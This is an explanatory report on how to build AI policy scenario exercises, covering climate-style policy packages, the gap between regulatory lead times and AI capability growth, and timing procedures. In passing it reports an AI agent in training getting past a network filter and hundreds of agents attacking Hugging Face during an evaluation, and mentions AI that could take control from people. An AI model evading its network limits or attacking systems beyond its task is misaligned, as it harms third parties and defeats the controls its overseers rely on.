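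These trajectories contain no treaties, hospitals or unemployment, so they don't include a policy's results, but they can still depend on policy. Hobbs and colleagues list regulation and policy among the things that could change the pace of AI, and say that both the direction and the size of the effect are uncertain. They also note that training larger models takes electricity and water, and that policy decisions affect access to both. In Chile, concerns about water temporarily halted a data centre project. Anyone who uses the "continues" trajectory is therefore assuming that enough data centres get their permits.

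The user also has more to add. To compare licensing with liability, the ministry from the earlier sections would have to decide who has the models, what they do with them and how often something goes wrong. Its officials could easily assume a policy in those additions without noticing. The advantage is that they would write the additions themselves and could keep a list of them.

### How climate researchers add policy back

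Climate researchers needed a more systematic method, because many teams wanted to test different policies against the same futures. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, describe one that divides a scenario into three parts:

- **A reference pathway** covers society and the economy, without climate policy and without damage from climate change.
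- **An outcome level** is the amount of extra heating by 2100, measured in watts per square metre. The four standard levels are 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5.
- **Shared policy assumptions** state what climate policy governments adopt. They are a policy package, a stated set of goals, instruments and obstacles that can be added to any baseline.

The pathways and outcome levels form a grid, with a column for each pathway and a row for each level. Some pathways lead to the high levels without climate policy, and the cells where they do hold the reference scenarios. The lower levels require policy. To find the effect of a policy, a researcher compares its scenario with the reference scenario in the same column, so that society starts out the same in both.

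The grid shows how far governments cut emissions but not how they do it. Two teams could both aim for 2.6 in the same society and still produce cost estimates that nobody can compare, because one assumed a worldwide carbon market and the other assumed separate national schemes. Teams therefore have to write down the policy package separately.

A policy package's goals might be emission targets or limits on the damage people suffer. Its instruments might be carbon taxes, subsidies or an international fund for adaptation. Its obstacles are limits on using those instruments, such as a group of countries that stays outside the agreement until 2040. If an obstacle comes from society at large, Kriegler and colleagues put it in the reference pathway instead. A large informal economy, for example, makes every tax hard to collect. In an AI exercise, a national shortage of engineers would go in the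 pathway, and a clause that denies the licensing office any power over open-weight models would go in the package.

Packages come in two kinds. A full package includes the target. "Hold heating to 2.6 with a global carbon tax" is a full package, and it fits only one row of the grid, because moving it to the 4.5 row would contradict its own goal. A reduced package leaves out the targets that the grid already covers. "A global carbon tax" is a reduced package, and a researcher can try it in both rows, with a higher tax in one than in the other. In short:

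full package = reduced package + outcome level

Only the reduced kind can serve as a third axis, because only it can vary while the society and the outcome level stay fixed. The same applies to any development goals already in the reference pathway.

The distinction matters even more for AI, because an AI exercise would usually start with a policy and then estimate the harm. Climate researchers can instead fix a level of heating and estimate the cost of staying within it, because heating is a physical quantity that their models share. AI has no comparable agreed measure of harm. If a ministry's licensing package included the goal "serious accidents fall to ten a year", and officials wrote the scenario to match, the test would be circular. The package should describe the licences and their limits, and leave the number of accidents to be estimated in the exercise.

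### A small matrix for AI

The ministry could build a small version from two capability paths, two geopolitical settings and three reduced packages. AI in 2030 has a GO-Science capability score of 1 on the slow path and 5 on the fast path. The main AI powers are willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres in the cooperative setting, but refuse in the rival one.

| Package | Instruments | Obstacles |
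|---|---|---|
| Current rules | The AI laws in force today | Limits already in those laws |
| Licences | Current rules, plus a licence before any powerful model is released | No power over models that people download from abroad |
| Licences and treaty | The same, plus mutual inspection of the largest training runs | Inspectors can miss secret sites |

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells. The figures for harm below are invented.

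| Package | Slow, cooperative | Slow, rival | Fast, cooperative | Fast, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Licences | 12 | 24 | 40 | 72 |
| Licences and treaty | 8 | Inconsistent | 25 | Inconsistent |

The official should read down the columns to compare policies. Licences reduce harm by 8, 6, 10 and 8. Where a treaty is possible, it reduces harm by another 4 on the slow path and 15 on the fast one. Reading along a row shows her how much the harm under one policy depends on the world, which is useful for planning but doesn't help her choose a policy.

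Two cells are inconsistent because the rival setting is defined as one where the powers refuse inspection. Kriegler and colleagues give the similar example of a world broken into regional blocs, which can hardly have a global carbon market. A bad result doesn't make a cell inconsistent. Licences leave harm at 72 in the fast, rival world, which is a poor outcome but a coherent story. If the designers crossed out that cell because licensing "couldn't cope" there, they would be discarding the evidence against licensing.

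Because of the gaps, averaging along the rows reintroduces confounding. The treaty package appears only in the two cooperative worlds, which are safer anyway. Its row averages 16.5 and the current rules' row averages 45, so the package seems to lower the average by 28.5. In the two cooperative worlds alone, the current rules average 35, so the difference is 18.5.

Designers can also fill an inconsistent cell on purpose. Kriegler and colleagues say it can help analysis to run an idealised policy that doesn't quite fit its world. An official might write "treaty holds anyway" in the fast, rival column to see how much difference the refusal to inspect makes. She should label the figure as idealised and keep it out of the ranking. Even the consistent treaty cells show only the value of having a treaty, which is different from the value of trying to get one.

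### Which laws belong in the baseline?

Several governments already have AI laws, so a critic could fairly object to comparing new policies with a world that has none. Climate researchers met this objection when Europe put a price on carbon, because a reference scenario without that price no longer matched reality. Kriegler and colleagues therefore suggest a minimal package of existing policies that researchers can add to any reference pathway. Adding it produces a current-policy baseline, which includes laws already adopted but no new ones. Researchers can still represent a world with no climate policy by leaving the package empty.

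The newest climate scenarios rely more heavily on current policy. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, 2026) describes seven scenarios that climate modelling centres around the world will run. The Medium scenario freezes climate policies as they stood in 2025. It includes only policies that governments are officially carrying out and excludes pledges with no policy behind them. Researchers can use it as a benchmark for the costs and benefits of doing more.

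The scenario with the highest emissions also includes policy decisions, since governments in it weaken or abandon their existing climate policies. Van Vuuren states that it is not the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. He also writes that the highest scenario from the previous round is no longer plausible, partly because climate policy has emerged since. AI scenarios could become outdated in the same way, as governments adopt laws that the writers left out.

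The designers have to decide what counts as "current policy" in the baseline. Suppose a parliament passes a reporting law in 2026 and the duties begin in 2028. If the baseline includes only duties already in effect, it omits this law, and a ministry testing a licensing law may credit it with what the reporting law achieves. It makes more sense to include the reporting law from 2028 and to state this in the baseline.

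Designers also have to decide what it means to freeze a law while AI keeps changing. Suppose the law covers any model trained with at least as much computing power as the largest model of 2026. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. If it quadruples each year after 2026, the largest model of 2030 would use 4⁴ = 256 times the threshold, and the law would probably cover many models instead of one.

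But the computing power needed for a given level of performance also halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, according to the same OECD paper. At that rate, six halvings between 2026 and 2030 would let a developer match the 2026 model with 1/64 of the computing power, far below the threshold. The same frozen text would therefore cover many more models but miss new ones as capable as the model it was written for.

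A designer could freeze the text of the law, or could freeze its ambition by assuming that regulators keep adjusting the threshold to cover the same capabilities. Kriegler and colleagues leave open which of these to choose for climate policy. For AI, the two choices could lead to different rules within a few years, so a careful designer would try both.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A ministry considering a new law should use current policy, because it wants to know what the law would add. A parliament considering repeal needs the current laws minus the one in question. In the fast, cooperative column of the matrix, harm is 50 under current rules and 40 with licences. Suppose it would be 60 with no AI law. The licences then reduce harm by 10, while all AI law, including the licences, reduces it by 20. An advocate who cited the 20 in support of the licensing bill would be claiming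 twice what the bill adds.

### Where policy ends and society begins

Even with a good list of laws, it can be hard to say which ones are AI policy. Kriegler and colleagues sort climate policies by motive. A policy belongs in the reference pathway if governments would adopt it, at the same strictness, in a world without climate policy. For example, a rule that power companies must use some renewable energy is part of the pathway if the government adopted it for energy security. If the government later tightens the rule to cut emissions, only the tightening goes into the package.

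By this rule, ordinary planning law belongs in the background of an AI exercise, and a fast track for data centres belongs in a package. Export controls on advanced chips are harder to place, because a government may use them to weaken a rival's army, help its own industry and slow down dangerous AI at the same time. Kriegler and colleagues admit that such cases need ad hoc judgement. They care most that researchers clearly assign each policy to either the background or a package.

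Sorting policies by motive suits researchers who write for many different users. It can mislead a single decision-maker, because a policy's motive doesn't always show whether that decision-maker can change it. British planning law would exist without AI, but a British government can change it, and it does real damage in the Transformation Economy scenario. A government open to planning reform should therefore vary planning law between packages instead of leaving it in the background.

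A policy can also change the scenario it is added to. In the climate framework, a carbon tax alters how people use energy and land, so researchers have to adjust the reference pathway. A licensing law might similarly slow developers down or send them abroad, or it might make customers trust AI more and buy more of it. The "fast path" would then differ with and without licences. The ministry could hold only the starting conditions fixed, such as the chips, money and know-how available on the day of the vote, and count any later change in capability as a result of the law. As a simpler check, GO-Science asks its users whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely.

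Climate researchers also separate cause from effect elsewhere in their scenarios. Van Vuuren asks the teams that write the emissions scenarios to leave out the damage from climate change, because other researchers will estimate it later and would otherwise count it twice. The drawback is that the scenarios are plausible only if one ignores the damage, which is hardest to do in the high-emission scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

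GO-Science's exclusion of new policy is hard to believe in the same places. In Slow Burn, a reader can easily accept that the British government does nothing new about AI. In Transformation Economy, the government still does nothing new even though unemployment is at recession levels, tax revenue is falling and AI has become the decisive political issue. GO-Science conceded in the earlier report that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. The assumption is acceptable in a baseline, which only has to show the conditions a policy would face. But it makes the worst scenarios the least realistic about politics, so officials shouldn't use them to guess what a future government would do.

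### Keeping the matrix small

Each new driver or package multiplies the number of cells. With three capability paths, three geopolitical settings and five packages, the ministry would have 45 cells instead of 12. If it used all six of GO-Science's uncertainties at all five levels, it would have 5⁶ = 15,625 possible worlds. Three packages would make that 46,875 cells, though many of them would be inconsistent. A computer might be able to handle that many, but a workshop that spent twenty minutes on each cell would need four hours for 12 cells and fifteen hours for 45.

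Kriegler and colleagues recommend a small number of generic packages, with more detailed versions for the projects that need them. Their example has four packages, which differ mainly in how far countries cooperate, when they begin and how much they help each other adapt. Combining these with four levels of heating still makes 16 combinations for every reference pathway. The drawback for a ministry is that a minister has to choose between two actual bills, and a generic package such as "strong regulation" may leave out the detail that distinguishes them.

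If there is time for only six cells, designers could cover three policy packages in two worlds or one package in each of six worlds. Only the first choice allows a comparison of policies, though the second looks more varied. The new climate scenarios are closer to the second. Van Vuuren describes two with roughly the same emissions until about 2050, after which governments act in only one. They are a poor test of late action because one assumes nationalism and regional conflict, while the other assumes rapid growth and strong international institutions. This doesn't matter for climate models, which use only emissions and land use as inputs. Measuring the effect of late action would require another version of the late-action scenario, with the same society but no change of policy.

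## How far apart are the timescales of regulation and AI capability?

A current-policy baseline needs the date on which each law's duties start to apply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, and some of its duties will not apply until August 2028. The length of the software tasks that the best AI systems can complete has doubled every few months. The gap between these timescales depends on which stage of the law one counts from, which legal instrument a government uses and which estimate of the doubling time is right.

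### The stages of regulatory time

Before a law can work, someone has to notice a problem, officials have to draft a rule, and legislators have to adopt it. The law's duties then begin to apply, a regulator gains the power to enforce them, and legislators may later revise the text. The stages for the AI Act ran as follows.

| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 | No clear start |
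| Drafting | The Commission turned the white paper into the proposal of April 2021 | 14 months |
| Adoption | Parliament and Council reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024 | 39 months |
| Application | Bans on some uses began in February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models in August 2025; high-risk duties follow in December 2027 and August 2028 | 6, 12, 40 and 48 months after entry into force |
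| Enforcement | The Commission gained powers over developers of general-purpose models in August 2026 | 24 months after entry into force |
| Revision | The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the change became law in July 2026 | 8 months |

The high-risk duties apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from December 2027 instead of August 2026. They apply to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028 instead of August 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

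The measured delay depends heavily on the starting point. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Legislators added one during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the question of how to regulate these models urgent. Enforcement powers over them came 63 months after the proposal but 44 months after ChatGPT's release. A designer who used the longer figure would overstate how long the EU took to respond to chatbots.

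Noticing is the hardest stage to put a date on, and it depends on measurements that are themselves slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, needed an update nine months after its first edition. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

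Regulation can be revised faster than people expect. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, predicted that the AI Act would be difficult to amend, yet the EU amended it within eight months. But that amendment gave companies more time, and a stricter one would probably meet more resistance. Some changes to the Act are quicker because they don't need a new law. For example, the Commission can adjust the computing threshold for the Act's strictest model rules.

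### Faster and slower instruments

Governments and companies have tools that can take effect much faster than an EU regulation. The times below run from the final decision to the first effect, so they exclude any earlier negotiations.

| Instrument | Example | Time to first effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | AI Act, approved May 2024 | 8 months for the first bans, 42 for the first high-risk duties | Legislators can postpone duties before they begin |
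| US state law with delayed audits | Illinois SB 315 | Longer for independent audits than for the law's other duties | Early duties operate without an outside check |
| US state law without audits | California SB 53, signed September 2025 | 3 months | Relies mainly on what developers disclose |
| Executive order | President Biden's AI order, October 2023 | 90 days for the first reporting duties | The next president revoked it in January 2025 |
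| Export control | US limits on chip sales to China, October 2022 | Two weeks or less | Sellers can design products that stay within the limits |
| Voluntary accord | White House accord with six companies, September 2026 | No legal deadline | Nobody can enforce it in court |
| A company's own pause | OpenAI, September 2026 | About 5 days | The company decides when to resume |

Fast instruments are often easy to undo or avoid. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. After the 2022 chip controls, Nvidia offered Chinese customers a modified chip that complied, and the US government took about a year to tighten the controls. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but the companies police themselves, as the title of the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) indicates.

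Even the five-day figure for OpenAI's pause depends on which event is counted as the trigger. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past a network filter. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer, which would mean OpenAI took several weeks to respond.

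Audits are slow to start because a state needs qualified auditors and standards for them to audit against. Until audit requirements take effect, companies decide what outsiders see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from METR's report.

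### What a time horizon measures

METR also produces the best-known measure of how fast AI capability grows. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

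p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

The 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success is even across tasks of that length overall, but it varies from task to task. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

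*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's 50% horizon estimates. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. It solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate the limit of its abilities. For the same reason, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

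### How fast the horizon doubles

Three estimates of the doubling time are in common use:

- **About seven months.** METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the full series of models, which begins in 2019.
- **About four months.** Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this figure for METR's original plot. The UK's AI Security Institute got 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).
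- **89 days.** This is METR's January 2026 figure for models released since 2024. It comes from a table that predates a correction in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models, so it is probably a little too short.

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Designers planning an exercise about the next two years have reason to favour recent data, but a short period contains few models, so a single lucky result can shift the trend.

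METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America, the researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

An outside blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), also checked the method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including the attempts where people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error doesn't affect the growth rate if it is the same for every model, but it would if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder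 tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to examine.

### Converting months into growth

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon grows during any interval by:

growth = 2^(interval / doubling time)

An 18-month legislative step contains 4.5 doublings at four months each, which is an increase by a factor of about 23. The factor is about 6 with the seven-month estimate and about 71 with the 89-day one.

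| Interval | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, from signature to effect for California SB 53 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 8 months, to revise the AI Act | 2.2 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 months, the delay to the first high-risk duties | 5 | 16 | 44 |
| 18 months, a typical legislative step | 6 | 23 | 71 |

Uncertainty about the doubling time therefore matters more for slow laws than for fast ones. Over three months, the largest factor is about one and a half times the smallest, but over 18 months it is 12 times the smallest. Over the 39 months it took to adopt the AI Act, the factors would run from about 48 to more than 10,000, a range too wide to plan with. Even ErnestScribbler's 10% matters, because changing a four-month doubling time by that much in either direction moves the 18-month factor from 23 to as low as 17 or as high as 32.

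Lee's figures allow a rough check of the formula. The horizon grew from four minutes with GPT-4 to three hours with GPT-5, a factor of 45 in 29 months, so it doubled about every 5.3 months. Over the same period, the formula gives a factor of 18 with the seven-month estimate and 152 with the four-month one.

The doubling time may also shorten if AI speeds up AI research. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's investigators report that scores for Anthropic's models on a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attribute most of the acceleration to AI. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to about 2.1 months, and time horizons would grow about 375-fold in 18 months.

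That could be the fast case in an exercise, but it is a poor central estimate because it comes from one company and outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain. METR's investigators are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of the things a company can spend more on.

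### What the factor does not measure

A factor of 23 means a model can complete software tasks 23 times as long at the same success rate, but harm, profit and unemployment don't necessarily grow by the same factor. A chatbot may give a teenager dangerous advice at any time horizon, while a model may need to pass a certain level before it can help at all with a complex cyberattack.

Equal multiples of time horizon also don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and o1 have time horizons close to the two ends of that easier range, so some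 of the growth between them may have been easier to achieve than it looks.

METR's tasks are also less messy than most work. By METR's own account, a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites these differences and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR agrees that its results don't transfer directly to whole jobs, but it found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's November tests are consistent with this, since AI models designed evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

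Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. He also argues that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

At lower success rates, the length of task that the same company's agents can handle seems to grow fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a success rate of about one in four more than doubled in seven months.

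A regulator may care about either success rate. A hospital that wants to let AI work unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time, but a criminal who can try an attack a hundred times may be satisfied with one success in four. An exercise about medical AI could therefore use a slower capability path than one about cyberattacks, even if both concern the same models in the same year.

### Acting too early or too late

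Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) called the gap between law and technology the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant gave two causes: lawmakers write rules as though the technology of their day would stay the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt. Faster procedures address only the second cause. A statute passed in a week could still define AI in a way that is out of date two years later.

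Regulating quickly also has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's advice for this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

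The Centre for Future Generations warns in its analysis that the AI Act may be premature and could lock institutions into rules that don't fit how AI develops, but also that the time for shaping AI is running out. These warnings are compatible, but the first favours broad powers that a regulator can adjust, while the second favours firm duties that start soon.

Regulators learn less from waiting when AI progresses quickly. Suppose the ministry from the earlier sections delays its licensing law for 18 months to learn from accidents. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, the newest models it has to license after the delay will handle tasks about 23 times as long as the newest models could at the start. The ministry's findings about what models can do will probably be out of date by then, though its findings about careless users may still hold. One response is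 to tie legal duties to measured capability instead of a date.

### The case for watching adoption instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that law does not have to keep up with AI capability. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products on them and from adopting those products. Invention may be fast, but people and organisations change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and rules already demand caution.

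On this view, there is more time to regulate how AI is used than the doubling figures suggest. A rule that employers must not discriminate applies whether the hiring software has a time horizon of four minutes or 12 hours. A hospital regulator can require evidence that a diagnostic tool works without knowing how it was trained. Bengio and colleagues, who are much more worried about the pace of AI, also accept that people need time to fit AI into their work.

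The strongest reply is that AI companies adopt their own models almost at once. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. If such use speeds up research, capability can keep growing quickly while hospitals and law firms are still deciding what to buy. But some evidence from AI companies supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, while the company's measured progress had only roughly doubled. Either the staff overestimate the benefit, or other parts of research hold it back, or the benefit is too recent to appear in the scores.

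Some harm also occurs before anyone adopts a product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) describes how the agents worked together. A rule for hospitals or employers would not have applied, because neither was involved. A liability law might have applied, but Hugging Face could sue only after the damage was done.

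The ministry's two drafts therefore have to keep up with different rates of change. Its licensing office would have to judge each model before release, so its tests could become outdated as fast as capabilities advance. Liability applies once harm occurs, so for ordinary products the number of cases would grow with adoption, and courts would have longer to learn. Courts would not have that extra time if an unreleased model carried out an attack, and the liability draft would then be as exposed to fast progress as the licensing draft.

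## How can one exercise represent both timescales?

An exercise can give laws and AI capabilities separate dates in each scenario, so that the same law takes effect in time in one scenario and too late in another. How easily it can do this depends on how its designers represent time. They can describe a single end year, tell a story month by month, order events by capability milestones, or use time steps that get shorter as events speed up.

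### Four ways to lay out time

A snapshot describes the world in a single future year. Both of the UK government's sets of scenarios are snapshots of 2030. GO-Science described outcomes, such as which cognitive tasks people will still do better than AI, because descriptions of individual models could soon be out of date. A snapshot is short, and an official can read it and ask what it would mean for her department.

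However, a snapshot doesn't show the order of events. Suppose the ministry's licensing law would start in 2028, and models that can carry out serious cyberattacks might arrive in 2027 or 2029. Either way, both would exist in 2030, so the official couldn't tell from a 2030 snapshot which came first. GO-Science also says that the real future could move from one scenario into another. The ministry might start drafting a law in Slow Burn and finish it in Take-Off, but two separate snapshots wouldn't show that.

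A dated narrative keeps events in order. The best-known example for AI is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, described the design in a 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The story starts on the day of publication and runs to about 50 pages, with a page or two for each period. For each one, the writers described what they thought was most likely to happen next. The chapter for late 2025 gives the computing power behind a fictional company's latest model, so a reader can place a law at a given date and look up what AI can do by then in the story.

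But every added detail could turn out to be wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. By August 2026, the team judged that AI was advancing 70 to 90% as fast as the story had predicted, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy. At that pace, an event dated 24 months after publication would take 27 to 34 months. A law with a 30-month lead time, which would come after the event in the story, might therefore come before it in reality.

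A milestone timeline avoids this problem by measuring the time from one capability to another. Lifland used one to compare policies for the AI Futures Project's next scenario. It starts with the automated coder, which the project defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. It ends with AI that could take control away from people. Hamamoto reports that Lifland estimates this would take about one year in an all-out race, a year and a half with domestic regulation, and six years under a verified agreement with China. These estimates can still be useful if the automated coder arrives two years earlier than he expected.

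Lawmaking, however, has to be measured in months and years rather than milestones. If a statute takes 24 months and the all-out race lasts 12, the legislature has to start at least 12 months before the automated coder arrives to finish by the end of the race, and nobody knows when the automated coder will arrive. Elections also happen on fixed dates, whatever AI can do by then. The milestones might also come in a different order. If models become dangerous at cyberattacks before they can replace a company's engineers, a law scheduled around the automated coder would be timed to the wrong event.

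The fourth design varies how much time each step covers. *AI 2027* starts with longer periods and eventually goes month by month as its fictional companies get closer to automating AI research. Organisers of a game can do the same with turns, the rounds in which players act. One turn might stand for a year at the start and a month at the end, which leaves more of the session for the busiest period.

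Shortening turns during the game can easily distort lead times and staff capacity. If turns shrink from a year to a month, a statute that takes two turns will take two years at the start of the game but only two months at the end. A ministry limited to one action per turn would go from one action a year to twelve, with no extra staff. Organisers can avoid both problems by counting lead times and staff time in months. If turns get shorter only in scenarios with fast AI progress, players will guess what is coming, so it is safer to shorten them on the same schedule in every session.

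### The lead-time procedure

With any of these designs except a pure snapshot, designers can keep the two timescales separate in four steps:

1. List each policy option with its lead time and everything it needs before it can work, such as staff, a technical standard or another country's consent.
2. Set the date of each capability milestone separately in each scenario, without looking at the list of options.
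3. Let an option change the story only after its lead time has passed and its prerequisites exist.
4. Record what happens between the decision and the option's first effect.

In an invented example, the exercise has one critical capability and three policy options. A voluntary commitment by developers takes effect in month 2, an executive order in month 6, and a statute in month 24. The capability arrives in month 10 in the fast world and month 30 in the slow one.

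| Option | First effect | Fast world, capability in month 10 | Slow world, capability in month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Month 2 | 8 months early | 28 months early |
| Executive order | Month 6 | 4 months early | 24 months early |
| Statute | Month 24 | 14 months late | 6 months early |

The table doesn't show which option is best, because an early option may be weak. Suppose the capability causes 10 units of harm a month once it arrives, of which the commitment prevents 1, the order 4 and the statute 8. In the fast world, the order has prevented 4 × 26 = 104 units by month 36, and the statute 8 × 12 = 96. By month 48 the statute is ahead, with 192 to the order's 152. The two are level in month 38, so which one looks better depends on whether the study ends after three years or four.

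This assumes that harm builds up steadily. If the main danger is a single disaster soon after month 10, the statute can't prevent it in the fast world, however strict it is. The designers therefore have to say which kind of harm they mean before they can tell how much 14 months matters.

An option can also end, as President Biden's AI order did. If a new president revoked the order in the example in month 21, 15 months after its first effect, it would prevent only 4 × 11 = 44 units in the fast world. The government could also keep the order in force until the statute replaced it in month 24. Together they would prevent 56 + 192 = 248 units by month 48, more than either would alone.

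The lead times need ranges too. A 16-month delay, like the one to the AI Act's first high-risk duties, would move the statute to month 40, making it 10 months late in the slow world instead of 6 months early. Executive action can also take longer than it appears to. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations had advanced, by a strict count that required public evidence. But an agency can make progress on a recommendation long before the recommendation has any practical effect.

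Some options are slow because they require construction. The Centre for Future Generations lists AI-powered cyber defence among Europe's immediate actions. It puts a high-security data centre in a different group and argues that Europe should start on it now, because physical infrastructure takes years. A government that sorts options by how long they take can see which decisions it can postpone. In the slow world, it could wait up to six months before starting on the statute and two years before starting on the order.

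Designers can easily neglect the fourth step because little seems to happen in the months before a law takes effect. In the fast world, the capability exists for 14 months before the statute applies. A developer might publish a powerful model's weights in month 15, and a licensing office that opens in month 24 could not recall the copies. Another might rush a release in month 23 to avoid needing a licence. If the designers record only how things stand in month 24, the exercise will give the licensing office a problem it can solve but omit earlier releases that it can't reverse.

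### How writing out a pause revealed a missing step

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project describes how it found a missing prerequisite in its own plan by writing the plan as a story. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. When they got to that part, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and much of that technology did not exist. They went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story. The exercise also changed which policies they wanted governments to work on now.

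They discover the effect of lead times. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the verification technology would take one to two years to get ready. Suppose it takes 18 months, and negotiating the pause takes 12. If engineers start only when the diplomats finish, the pause becomes verifiable in month 30. If both start at once, it becomes verifiable in month 18, when the technology is ready. With a superhuman coder due in month 24, only the second schedule makes the pause verifiable in time, even though the treaty text is the same in both.

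An official could have found this by listing prerequisites, without writing a story, but only if she had thought to include verification. People tend to notice such requirements when they have to write down what happens next. The AI Futures Project also recommends asking whether every actor in the story has already done what best serves its interests. For the pause, this means asking what China would do if it could cheat without being caught.

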